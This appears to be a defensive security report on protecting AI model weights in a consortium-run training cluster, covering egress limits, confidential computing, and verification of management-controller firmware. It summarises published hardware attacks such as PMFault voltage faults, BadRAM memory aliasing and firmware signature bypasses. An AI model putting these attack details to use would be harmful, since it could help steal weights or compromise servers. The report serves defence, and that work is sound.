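*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned RAND's highest security level into draft requirements. The design has no connections to outside networks. Systems that use the weights are in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. A consortium could use the same method to give each member its agreed copy at the end of a run.

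Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. They have not yet chosen a speed, which they say depends on the size of the model and the expected attackers. They note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

The draft does not mention management controllers. Its limit applies to all data leaving an enclave, so it would cover the controllers' traffic if the operator drew the boundary to include the management network. But an operator might treat that network as part of the building, like the cooling system, and leave it outside. A consortium that adopts the standard should therefore state that the management network is inside the boundary.

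The standard is a preliminary version from March 2026, and the group behind it aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal, calls for a US national effort to reach it.

### What Anthropic does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already limits outgoing data. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company announced these limits on 22 May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that stealing something as large as a model's weights causes unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being caught, so they were not yet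 that low. Introducing the limits had also forced Anthropic to learn how data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic designed these security measures to protect against attackers who don't work for states. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Anthropic's policy put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope for ASL-3. Those insiders are the main concern in a consortium of states. The members could copy Anthropic's method, but they would need lower limits and would have to check that the limits cover the management network.

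### What a limit on outgoing data cannot protect

Limits on data transfer work for weights because weights are large, but ten megabytes of training code would take less than 15 minutes to copy over a single serial line. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about the methods behind a model, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation.

If each member stored an encrypted copy of the model that could be opened only with everyone's consent, a member could gain access to the model by stealing just the key, which might be 32 bytes long. It wouldn't have to send any weights out of the building.

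A limit on network traffic leaving the building also can't stop someone from collecting the weights inside. A member's administrator could connect a laptop to the management network, receive the data at full speed and carry it out on a thumb-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. RAND's highest security level therefore includes very strict rules to keep even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people in secure areas at all times. In a consortium, they should come from different members.

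### Would a thief use an easier route?

A thief who can take over a controller or a host often has simpler options. RAND's report identifies 38 distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Stealing a laptop is much easier than taking over thousands of controllers. RAND also counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing reports about Meta and Mistral, but neither is known to have involved a controller.

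This is a good reason to deal with stray copies and careless access first, but it doesn't justify leaving the management network open. RAND points out that different kinds of attack can reach the weights independently, so strong protection against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. As a consortium closes the easier routes, an open management network becomes more attractive to attackers. PLATINUM's use of AMT also shows that a capable group may choose a management channel even when an ordinary one is available, because fewer people are watching it.

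Closing this route costs little compared with the cluster itself. It requires a device that limits outgoing traffic and a monitoring server inside the building, and it causes some inconvenience for remote staff. The benefit depends on what the members have agreed. If each member is entitled to a full copy of the weights, none has much reason to steal one, and the limit mainly protects against outsiders. If nobody may have a copy without the others' consent, every member has a motive to steal one, and its staff may already have the access they need.

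## Do encryption and isolation keep a hostile controller out?

Confidential computing, a set of processor and accelerator features that encrypt and isolate a workload, would stop a hostile controller from reading or changing most of a training job, but not from switching the job off. Researchers have also extracted a secret key from a protected Intel workload through a server's controller, and NVIDIA's August 2025 documents do not list the GB200 rack's main processors among those that support confidential computing.

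### How a processor shuts out its operator

A virtual machine is a complete operating system that runs as a program on a host, under software called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read everything inside it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are meant to remove that access, in four steps:

1. The processor creates a new key for the virtual machine and encrypts everything the machine writes to its private memory. Data is readable only inside the processor.
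2. The processor blocks the hypervisor and attached devices from using that private memory.
3. The processor signs an attestation report that includes a hash of the software the virtual machine started with.
4. The user checks the signature, the processor's firmware version and the hash, and only then sends the keys that unlock the data.

The last step protects against a controller that restarts the host with different software. That software would produce the wrong hash, so it would not receive the keys needed to read the encrypted checkpoints. Switching off Secure Boot would not help the attacker much either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the design assumes an attacker may already control the boot firmware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices.

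Software inside the virtual machine must separately encrypt data before handing it to a disk or network card. A hostile BlueField card would then carry only encrypted checkpoints. But none of this protects the job from people who have accounts inside the virtual machine, so the members still have to agree on who gets an account and what software the virtual machine runs.

### Extending the protection to the accelerator

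NVIDIA first offered a confidential mode on its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU keeps unencrypted data in memory inside its own package and blocks the host from reading it. Data travels between the GPU and the virtual machine through a "bounce buffer" in ordinary host memory. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there and the receiver decrypts it, so a controller that could read host memory would find only encrypted data in the buffer.

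The virtual machine also checks each GPU before using it. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU chip during manufacture. That key certifies a second key, which the GPU uses to sign a report on its firmware and settings. The checking software compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA that the GPU's certificate is still valid.

Members who distrust the United States may not like depending on an American company for this check. It is also awkward in a cluster without an internet connection. Isolated sites can check GPUs locally, but their list of revoked certificates may be out of date (Nertney 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*).

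### What happens to out-of-band commands

NVIDIA treats the controller as a threat. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, warn that the effects of a controller in the wrong hands "can be catastrophic". When confidential mode is on, they write, the GPU closes every management path that could reach the user's data and limits the others to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. The GPU accepts a firmware update from the controller only if NVIDIA has signed it.

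NVIDIA's documents differ on whether the controller can turn the mode off. Nertney's 2023 paper says that either the host or the controller can switch it, while an NVIDIA blog post mentions only commands from the host. Either way, the change takes effect only after a GPU reset, which erases the GPU's memory and keys. A hostile controller could therefore interrupt a job this way but not read the data left behind. But the job might then restart without protection if nobody repeated the GPU check.

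Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University ran the best independent test of these claims. They read every H100 control register that the host can address, about 4.2 million reads in total. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones were harmless.

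They also found that some traffic between the driver and the GPU had encrypted contents but readable labels. Someone with access to the host's memory could follow which operations were under way, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The researchers did not obtain the data itself through this weakness. They tested a single GPU from the host, not through a controller, and could not assess one of the six data paths because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

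### Linked GPUs and linked servers

The protection of the NVLink connections between GPUs depends on the generation. This is how Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the modes:

| Mode | GPUs per virtual machine | Link to the main processor | NVLink between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
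| Multiple GPUs, Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

The products arrived later than the table suggests. NVIDIA (2025) said in release notes from the same month that Blackwell users could assign only one GPU to each confidential virtual machine, a limitation it called temporary. A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the speed of training and inference on a server with eight B200 GPUs in confidential mode, but assumed that the mode was secure.

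The host also keeps some control over the connections between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on servers with B300 GPUs, the host runs the software that manages the switches between them. The virtual machine can check that the links are healthy, but a controller that had taken over the host could presumably disrupt them.

Training across many servers is harder still. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with a GPU without copying it through the host's memory. NVIDIA's release notes list this as incompatible with confidential mode, so a job would have to send the data through the virtual machine and encrypt it again for the network. The benchmark study describes transfers between servers as structurally harder in this mode but does not measure the overhead. For a run on 2,000 hosts, that overhead might determine whether the consortium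 can use confidential computing.

A more basic problem is that the GB200 rack may not support the mode at all. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the main processor must be an Intel chip with TDX or an AMD chip with SEV, and the GB200 uses NVIDIA's own. If they are right, the mode suits eight-GPU servers but not the racks that account for most of the controllers counted earlier. A consortium should ask NVIDIA which of its current racks support the mode before relying on it for security.

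### The limit on what devices can read

The IOMMU is the main defence against a controller that reads or writes the host's memory, and it works even without encryption. When a device tries to read or write an address, the IOMMU looks up the address in a table that the operating system or hypervisor wrote for that device. If the table has no matching entry, the IOMMU blocks the access.

The limit does not apply if the operator has turned the IOMMU off or set it to pass requests through unchanged, as some do for speed. It may also not apply during startup, before the operating system has written the tables. An attacker who has taken over the hypervisor can write a table that allows more access.

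Confidential computing largely removes this dependence on the hypervisor. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a device under TDX and SEV-SNP can reach only the pages the virtual machine has marked as shared, even if the IOMMU would allow more. A controller with the memory access that researchers demonstrated on HPE's iLO 4 should therefore be able to reach the bounce buffers but not the private memory, although the iLO 4 researchers did not test this.

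### PMFault: an attack through the voltage

A controller can attack a protected workload without reading memory. Processors make calculation errors when their voltage is slightly too low, and some errors expose secrets. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) caused such errors through the controller of a Supermicro X11SSL-CF server board with an Intel Xeon processor.

A management bus connected the controller to the voltage regulator, the chip that supplies the processor's voltage. Chen and Oswald found three ways to use this connection. They could install altered controller firmware over the network with a valid login, install it from the host with full rights on the host but no controller password, or have the unmodified controller pass commands to the regulator. None required physical access, although Chen and Oswald connected equipment to the board while working out how it was built.

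They attacked SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. They lowered the voltage while the enclave was calculating a digital signature, because an incorrect signature can contain enough information to work out the private key. In 253 automated tests over about nine hours, 194 produced errors and 66 (26 percent) revealed the key.

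Intel had blocked earlier voltage attacks by disabling the processor's undervolting control, but PMFault changed the voltage at the regulator instead. SGX attestation did not detect the attack, because it does not cover the baseboard management controller.

Chen and Oswald also raised the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the processor's maximum of 1.52, which permanently destroyed the processor within seconds. They repeated the experiment on a second processor and then stopped, partly because of the expense. On an ASRock board they could not set the voltage precisely, but they could turn the regulator off and leave the server in a restart loop until someone physically disconnected the power.

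The researchers believed that all of Supermicro's 11th-generation (X11) boards were affected. They had crashed two other X11 models by lowering their voltage. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said it was looking into fixes for that generation, but *PMFault* does not mention a released fix.

The 12th-generation board that Supermicro lent Chen and Oswald, the X12DPi-NT6, was not vulnerable to these attacks. It checked firmware signatures, filtered commands to the regulator, and had no connection between the regulator and the host's management bus. Supermicro had added these protections before it heard about PMFault. But Binarly's later discovery of flaws in Supermicro's firmware checks, covered above, suggests that a signature check alone is not enough. Chen and Oswald recommend regulators with a fixed voltage limit and processors that monitor their own supply.

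PMFault did not test TDX, SEV-SNP or a GPU. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* notes that NVIDIA's H100 white paper gives little detail on how the chip manages voltage and frequency. The members would have to test whether voltage attacks work on their own servers, and they should treat any controller that can set the processor's voltage as something they have to trust.

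### BadRAM: a memory module with a false size

Each memory module has an identification chip that stores the module's size and timing, and the server reads this chip at startup. In the BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, researchers wrote a false size to the chip so that the module appeared to be twice its actual size. Two different addresses then led to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing.

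Aliasing defeats address-based protection because the processor guards one address while the attacker uses another that reaches the same memory. The data is still encrypted, but the attacker can save an old encrypted block and later write it back over a newer one. BadRAM used this against SEV-SNP to make an altered virtual machine pass attestation as a genuine one. A user who relied on that attestation would then have sent their keys to the attacker's software.

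AMD published a security bulletin in 2024 and supplied firmware that checks for aliases at startup. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes a different defence for SGX, in which a spare bit in error-correcting memory records whether protected software last wrote a piece of data. If protected software reads data that something else wrote, the system treats this as an attack.

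The BadRAM attack mainly relied on reprogramming memory modules by hand with cheap equipment, but some modules on sale had no write protection, so software on the host could reprogram them too. A controller could do the same if it was connected to the module's identification chip, the board allowed it to write to that chip, and the module was unlocked. It would be well placed to do this because it runs while the host is off, so it could write the false memory size and then start the host.

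This is an inference from how servers are wired, and neither BadRAM nor PMFault demonstrated it. The consortium can guard against it by buying write-protected modules, installing AMD's update and refusing to release keys to any processor that reports older firmware.

### Newer attacks, with and without physical access

Several later attacks require someone to open the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, lists Battering RAM, in which a small circuit between the memory module and the motherboard creates aliases after startup, once AMD's check has finished. Another group used a similar device on newer DDR5 memory to break protected workloads. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes an older attack that briefly disturbs the voltage of the security processor that manages AMD's keys.

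These attacks require inserting a circuit board, which a controller cannot do. They still matter because the member hosting the cluster has physical access to every server. AMD and Intel treat such attacks as outside the protection they promise. NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against devices on the memory bus as a goal, but NVIDIA relies on AMD and Intel to protect the host's memory. A consortium should therefore count only on the protection that AMD and Intel promise.

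At least one recent attack needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with that secret could presumably sign a report falsely claiming that the processor had the latest firmware. A hostile controller that had taken over the host might be able to use the same method. The result concerns one processor generation, which the consortium can exclude when it buys servers.

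### What encryption never covers

No form of confidential computing guarantees that a machine will keep running. Gu and colleagues note that attackers with control over the host can deny service at will, and NVIDIA also puts such attacks out of scope. A controller can send a job back to its last checkpoint by resetting a host. If it reset the host more often than the job saved checkpoints, the job would make no progress until the operators removed that host. A controller that can destroy processors, as in PMFault, could do more lasting damage.

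Power and temperature readings also remain available. Confidential mode limits what a GPU reports, but the server's controller and the power shelf measure electricity outside the GPU. If a training step takes 10 seconds and power drops while the hosts exchange results, one reading per second would show the length of each step. Checkpoints and restarts should be visible too. Total energy use gives a rough idea of how much computing went into the model, which some members may want to keep from the others.

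The weights are too large to leak through power readings. If each of the 12,371 controllers in the GB200 example recorded a two-byte power reading every second, together they would take about 468 days to collect one terabyte. Collecting a terabyte of information about the weights would take longer, because not every bit would carry such information.

An encryption key is a more realistic target. In the PLATYPUS attack of 2020, researchers recovered keys from SGX enclaves using only the energy readings that Intel processors provide to software. Intel responded by making those readings less precise. A controller that measures power at the voltage regulator would bypass that fix, much as PMFault bypassed the earlier one. However, the attack needs a very large number of fast, precise readings. The consortium could test whether a GPU server's sensors are good enough for this before trusting the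 server with a key.

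## How can anyone tell whether a controller's firmware is genuine?

Confidential computing lets outsiders check the software on a host, but not the firmware on the controller beside it. The most reliable way to check that firmware is to read the flash chip with separate equipment, which takes a technician several minutes per server. A dedicated security chip can check the controller's firmware each time the controller starts and report to an outsider, but on current NVIDIA hardware the outsider must trust certificates and reference values that NVIDIA issues. None of these methods can show that genuine firmware is harmless.

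### Why asking the controller is not enough

An administrator can't rely on what a controller reports about its own firmware, as iLOBleed's false version number showed. Asking for a hash of the firmware is no better, because altered firmware could store the genuine hash and send it on request.

Adding a random number to each question, so that the controller has to calculate a new answer, helps only a little. If the flash chip has room, altered firmware can keep a copy of the genuine version and calculate the answer from that. The check has to happen somewhere that altered firmware can't reach. The table lists the main methods, starting with the one that depends most on the controller.

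| Method | What it detects | What it relies on | Who holds the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | An altered update file | The firmware already running on the controller | The manufacturer |
| Secure boot | Altered firmware at startup, however it got there | Fixed code in the controller's chip, and every startup stage after it | Usually the manufacturer |
| Separate root-of-trust chip | Altered firmware in flash, before the controller starts | The separate chip and its own firmware | The manufacturer, or an operator that supplies its own chip |
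| Attestation | A difference between the loaded firmware and a published reference | The chip that signs the report, its certificate and the reference | The chip, with a certificate from its manufacturer |
| Reading the flash directly | Any difference from a reference copy | The reading equipment, the flash chip and the reference copy | Nobody, as the comparison needs no key |

### Signed updates

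To sign an update, the manufacturer calculates a hash of the firmware and processes it with its private key. The controller uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

Ivanov explains in *Broken Trust* (2025) that Supermicro's controllers check updates with a public key taken from the firmware they are running. An implant in that firmware could therefore replace the key or skip the check. The check also applies only to files that arrive through the update feature, so someone can avoid it by writing to the flash chip with a programmer or through an open hardware bridge from the host.

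NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw in Supermicro's signature check, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. The controller relied on the uploaded file to list which of its own parts the signature covered. An attacker with administrator rights on the controller could therefore prepare an altered file that still passed the check, and their code would run whenever the controller started. Ivanov warned that this could give an attacker lasting control of both the controller and the host.

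Repairing this and a similar flaw on a newer board took three rounds of patches over more than a year, because Binarly bypassed the first two. Ivanov examined the third round, from January 2026, on two boards. He confirmed that the patches blocked all the known attacks and stopped anyone from installing older, vulnerable firmware.

He was still concerned that Supermicro had not changed its signing key, because the old files still have valid signatures and only the other checks block them. He was also concerned that on the newer board, the X13SEM-F, Supermicro had put the new check in the controller's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier check ran in a protected environment. An attacker who already had full rights on that controller could potentially bypass the new check.

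*Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026*, from the reseller Thomas-Krenn, gives one of the flaws fixed that month a severity of 7.2 out of 10. MITRE's official record, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), lists no known exploitation as of that month. As with other flaws that require a login, the score probably understates the risk to a consortium.

### Secure boot on the controller

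A controller can have a secure boot separate from the host's. The first code to run is in permanent memory inside the controller's chip, and the public key for checking signatures, or a hash of it, is usually in fuses that nobody can reset. This code checks the signature on the next stage of the firmware before starting it. That stage checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and its programs. This method can catch a change made directly to the flash chip, which a check on updates cannot.

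A root of trust works only if every stage of startup performs its check. Supermicro's documentation for the X13SEM-F described a root-of-trust feature, but Ivanov found that at startup the controller checked only the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. An altered operating system that Binarly installed ran even with the feature on. Binarly had also found Supermicro boards that used test keys for part of the startup check, and the X13SEM-F still had this problem in September 2025. Supermicro replied that additional code checked the firmware against the proper keys.

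The January 2026 patches repaired the update check, but Ivanov does not report any change to the startup check. Someone who could write to the flash in another way might therefore still be able to run an altered operating system on that board.

HPE's iLO 5 had a longer chain of checks, but it accepted old components. In *HPE iLO 5 security*, Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, who had earlier taken over iLO 4, combined modified software from a recent version with an older version's operating system core. That core had a flaw, known since 2018, that let it load unsigned programs. Because HPE had signed the core, the earlier stages in the chain started it, and it then started the researchers' code.

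An attacker may try to install an older, flawed version of the firmware that still has a valid signature. The usual defence is a minimum version number stored in the chip's fuses, which the manufacturer raises after fixing a serious flaw. The chip then refuses anything older. Raising the number also prevents the owner from returning to an older version if the new one causes trouble.

HPE started encrypting iLO 5 updates in early 2020. Encryption hides the code from anyone without the key, but it doesn't stop a controller from running altered code. Gazet and colleagues needed about two months to get through two layers of encryption, and they thought its value to customers was unclear. Encryption could do harm in a consortium, because it prevents members from reviewing the code.

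HPE released iLO 5 version 2.41 on 26 March 2021 and told customers to install it immediately. Gazet and colleagues list it as the available fix but do not say whether it stops the old component from starting.

### A separate chip that checks first

The next step is to move the check from the controller to a separate root-of-trust chip. This chip gets power first, reads the controller's flash and checks the signature, and only then lets the controller start. An implant in the controller's firmware can't change the result unless it can also alter that chip.

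The main guidance on such designs is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by NIST, the US standards agency, and usually cited as SP 800-193. It recommends ways to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them. According to Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements*, a "protected" platform needs a trusted component that authenticates updates, and must also guard the firmware in storage and in working memory. A "recoverable" platform needs another trusted component for detection and recovery.

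NIST SP 800-193 calls for protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting corruption, and recovering from it. Signed updates cover only part of this. The X13SEM-F also tried to detect tampering, but it missed changes to the operating system. Even a controller that meets all three requirements perfectly will run whatever the holder of the signing key has signed, so SP 800-193 doesn't settle whom a consortium has to trust.

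NVIDIA calls its version an external root of trust, or eRoT. In the GB200 switch tray, the BMC, the main processor's boot firmware and the NVLink switch chips each have one. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes two flash stores for each protected component, and the eRoT reports on both. NVIDIA also routes BMC updates through the BMC's eRoT, so an implant in the BMC should not be able to approve its own replacement, though it could still block the update.

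NVIDIA's GPUs seem to work in a similar way. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a participant wrote that an external chip checks the GPU's firmware first and the GPU's internal startup code then checks it too. The post is not an official specification.

An operator can also supply its own chip. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes a small processor that Google puts on servers and network equipment in its data centres to identify each machine and measure its firmware. Google can do this because it has great influence over how its servers are designed. A consortium that buys finished racks would have to negotiate to have such a chip included.

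### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source designs could reduce dependence on one manufacturer. OpenTitan is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip. Caliptra is a block that chip designers build into a larger chip, such as a server processor.

OpenTitan is further along as a product. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was on sale in Chromebooks and that Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later in the year. Google says the chip's ownership transfer feature gives the owner full control of its own update schedule, without needing anyone else's signature. A consortium of states could in principle use this feature to replace the manufacturer's key with its own, but it would still have to decide which states should hold that key.

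Outside experts at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC have attacked the chip in a laboratory, working with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attempts to extract keys and cause errors with lasers, assuming an attacker who has the chip in hand. The article includes no list of flaws or measured results, but the test tools are open source, so a member's own laboratory could repeat the work.

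Members can check an open design against what they expect, but they can't easily confirm that the finished chip matches it. Nuvoton, which also makes BMC chips, produces the first OpenTitan chip. Google points out that anyone may manufacture the design, though this would be a large project for a consortium that wants a few thousand chips.

More of the companies that matter to AI clusters back Caliptra, including Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Writing for Microsoft in *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) says the first version handled identity and measurement, while version 2.1 is a complete root-of-trust subsystem. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, says the new design also supports ownership transfer. Its members are due to present version 2.2 at an industry conference in October 2026.

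These are releases of a design, which takes time to reach a server. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, an undated article that looks ahead to 2026, found that no vendor had announced a specific product line with Caliptra. It also notes that NVIDIA has its own proprietary root of trust and wants to keep both options. A consortium should therefore ask which chips in its order contain Caliptra rather than infer this from a company's membership.

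### Attestation to an outside verifier

A root-of-trust chip can stop altered firmware from starting, but the members also want evidence they can check remotely. SPDM, a standard from DMTF, which also publishes Redfish, lets the chip give them a signed report.

On NVIDIA's switch tray, the verifier logs in to the BMC and sends it a random number that hasn't been used before. The BMC passes the number to the eRoT, which signs it together with its measurements. The BMC sends the signed report back, but it can't forge the signature because only the eRoT can access the private key. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with reference values.

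The random number prevents a hostile controller from replaying an old report. However, the number is optional in the switch's own management software, and the BMC generates one if the user omits it. A hostile BMC could then return a report from before the tampering, so the verifier should always supply the number.

A hostile controller could also forward the request to an unaltered tray and return that tray's response, which would carry a valid signature from the wrong chip. This is an inference from the design, and NVIDIA does not report such an attack. A consortium can prevent it by recording each eRoT's serial number and certificate at installation and checking that the response comes from the expected eRoT.

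According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, the report contains hashes of both copies of the controller's firmware and of the version that started. It also covers the eRoT's own firmware, the fuses that block old versions, and any installed debugging permissions. Just after an update, the two copies may differ for a few minutes while the eRoT copies the new version across, so a mismatch then does not necessarily indicate tampering.

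The report has gaps. NVIDIA calls the hashes of the two copies "cached", which suggests that the eRoT reuses an earlier reading and might miss a later change until it reads the flash again. An attacker who exploits a flaw after startup can run code in the controller's memory without changing the firmware. The list also omits the controller's saved settings, where Moore found that hostile code could survive on one product line.

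NVIDIA controls most of what the verifier relies on. It certifies each eRoT's key and, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), doesn't support certificates from anyone else. It also signs and publishes the reference values, according to *SPDM Reference Measurements*. If someone at NVIDIA signed a hostile firmware version and published matching values, every check would pass.

Part of this may change. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October talk by Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD on a method for operators and tenants to install their own identity certificates. The method currently uses vendor-defined messages, and its developers expect DMTF to add it to version 1.5 of SPDM. A consortium could then check each chip at delivery and issue its own certificate for it. But these certificates only identify the device, and the manufacturer's key could still determine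 which firmware the device accepts.

Coverage is another problem, because the switch trays that these documents describe contain only 9 of the 89 controllers counted earlier in a GB200 rack. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists BlueField-3 cards and several ConnectX cards as further devices with SPDM attestation. Before buying, the consortium should get a list of every controller in the rack that can produce a report, particularly those in the compute trays.

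### Reading the flash chip

A technician can switch a server off, connect a programming device to the controller's flash chip and copy the chip's contents. The controller's code isn't running during the copying, so it can't influence the result. If each member brings its own programming device and compares the copy with a reference, no member has to rely on another's equipment.

This method is the only one in the table that can cover the saved settings as well as the firmware. Settings can legitimately differ between servers, so the members need a record of the correct settings for each one. Encrypted firmware is less of an obstacle, because if the manufacturer's encrypted file is stored unchanged, the members can compare it byte for byte without decrypting it. Some products, however, may encrypt the file differently for each device.

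Reading the flash chip directly can still miss tampering. Trammell Hudson's prototype altered the code on its way from the flash chip to the controller, so the chip itself would have looked clean. For this reason, technicians should also inspect the board for added parts. A flash programmer normally can't read memory inside another chip, which is where NVIDIA's eRoTs store their own firmware.

Members also need a reference copy of the firmware, which usually comes from the manufacturer. Checks on newly delivered servers also depend on the manufacturer. NIST has tested a way for buyers to confirm that a server's internal parts are genuine, but it relies on information that the vendor stored in the device. It can reveal a part that somebody swapped during shipping but offers little protection against the vendor.

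### What a genuine signature leaves open

All these checks compare the firmware with what the manufacturer approved, and the manufacturer can approve code with serious flaws. The 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA found in AMI's firmware were in the genuine product. A perfect attestation system would have passed that firmware, and an attacker could still have broken into it.

Signed code can also be malicious. An employee could add a back door, an intruder could alter the source code or the machine that compiles it, or a government could order a manufacturer under its jurisdiction to sign a special version. The last is a particular problem for a consortium, because one member may have legal power over the manufacturer that the others lack.

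A controller's manufacturer could send firmware containing an implant to a single customer. The signature would be valid, and no other customer would have a copy to compare. Detecting this requires knowing what the source code does, whether the compiled firmware matches it, and whether other customers get the same version.

### Reading and compiling the code

Experts can review the source code before anyone installs the firmware. Microsoft paid the security company NCC Group to assess an early version of Caliptra in August and September 2023, and NCC Group published the results in its *Public Report* (2023). Members of a consortium could commission similar reviews of their controllers' code, though each member would probably want to choose its own reviewer. A skilled author can disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake, so a review makes a back door less likely but can't rule one out.

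Reviewing the source code is also of limited use if the controller runs something else. Compiling the same source twice can give slightly different files because of dates, folder names or the order in which tools process things. A reproducible build removes these differences. Yocto Project's *Reproducible Builds* defines it as one that produces the same output from the same input, regardless of when, in which folder or on which underlying system it runs.

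Each member can then compile the firmware in its own country and compare hashes. If five members all get the same hash, tampering with just one member's build machine can't have changed the result. *Reproducible Builds All The Way Down*, an OSFC conference abstract, says identical files give "a strong link" between the source code and the firmware.

All the members of a consortium could still get the same wrong result if they used the same compromised compiler. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* describes a project that compares two builds of coreboot, open-source boot firmware for hosts, but both builds use the same compiler tools. A consortium should have each member obtain or build the compiler independently.

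Signatures also complicate the comparison, because the manufacturer's file contains a signature and the members' own builds don't. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* describes a tool for comparing firmware that differs only in its embedded signatures. The members would have to agree in advance on which parts of the file may differ.

OpenBMC meets some of these conditions. Anyone can review its source code, which includes Yocto's reproducibility test. The test labels files as the same, different or missing, but OpenBMC's firmware may not pass it. Server makers also adapt OpenBMC before shipping it, so a member can reproduce a particular product's firmware only if the vendor supplies all its changes and build settings. With proprietary firmware such as iLO or MegaRAC, members would need the vendor's agreement even to start.

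### Public logs of signed versions

A public log could reveal a special firmware version that the manufacturer made for one customer. The manufacturer adds the hash of every version it signs to the log, and nobody can remove or change an entry without others noticing. The members configure their verifiers to reject any firmware that isn't in the log.

Such logs usually combine the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final hash, so members who keep old copies of it can detect a rewritten history. Proving that a version is in a log of n entries takes only about log₂(n) hashes, or about 10 for 1,000 versions. Members should also compare final hashes with each other, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

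The log makes secret firmware versions harder to use, but somebody still has to examine the entries. A hostile version can be logged alongside the normal ones and go unnoticed if nobody reads its code.

A talk planned for 15 October 2026 proposes a log of this kind for BMCs. According to CHIPS Alliance's abstract, Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense want to record each software package in the firmware separately, so that a verifier could check each one against a public log. Controllers now get their firmware as one large signed file, so nobody can update or measure a single package without signing the whole file again. The speakers plan to demonstrate the proposal with Yocto, and they do not present it as a feature of any product on sale.

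NVIDIA's published reference values provide some of the benefits of a public log, since customers can compare them. But NVIDIA alone maintains them, and a signed list lacks a public log's protection against undetected changes by its operator. None of the BMC products discussed here has been shown to combine open source code, reproducible firmware and a public log. OpenBMC is probably the best starting point, because a consortium could arrange the missing parts itself if the hardware accepted the consortium's signing key.

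### How many controllers to inspect

Remote attestation can quickly check every supported controller, but reading the firmware directly is slow. At ten minutes per controller, a cluster with 5,000 controllers would take about 833 hours of work. The consortium could inspect a random sample instead, and its chance of catching tampering would depend mostly on how many controllers an attacker had altered.

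Suppose someone has altered 50 of the 5,000 controllers, or 1 percent, and technicians inspect 300 at random. Each pick has about a 99 percent chance of being an unaltered controller, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The technicians therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered controller. The exact figure is 95.5 percent, because they don't inspect the same controller twice.

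If there is only one altered controller, the chance of finding it is 300 / 5,000, or 6 percent.

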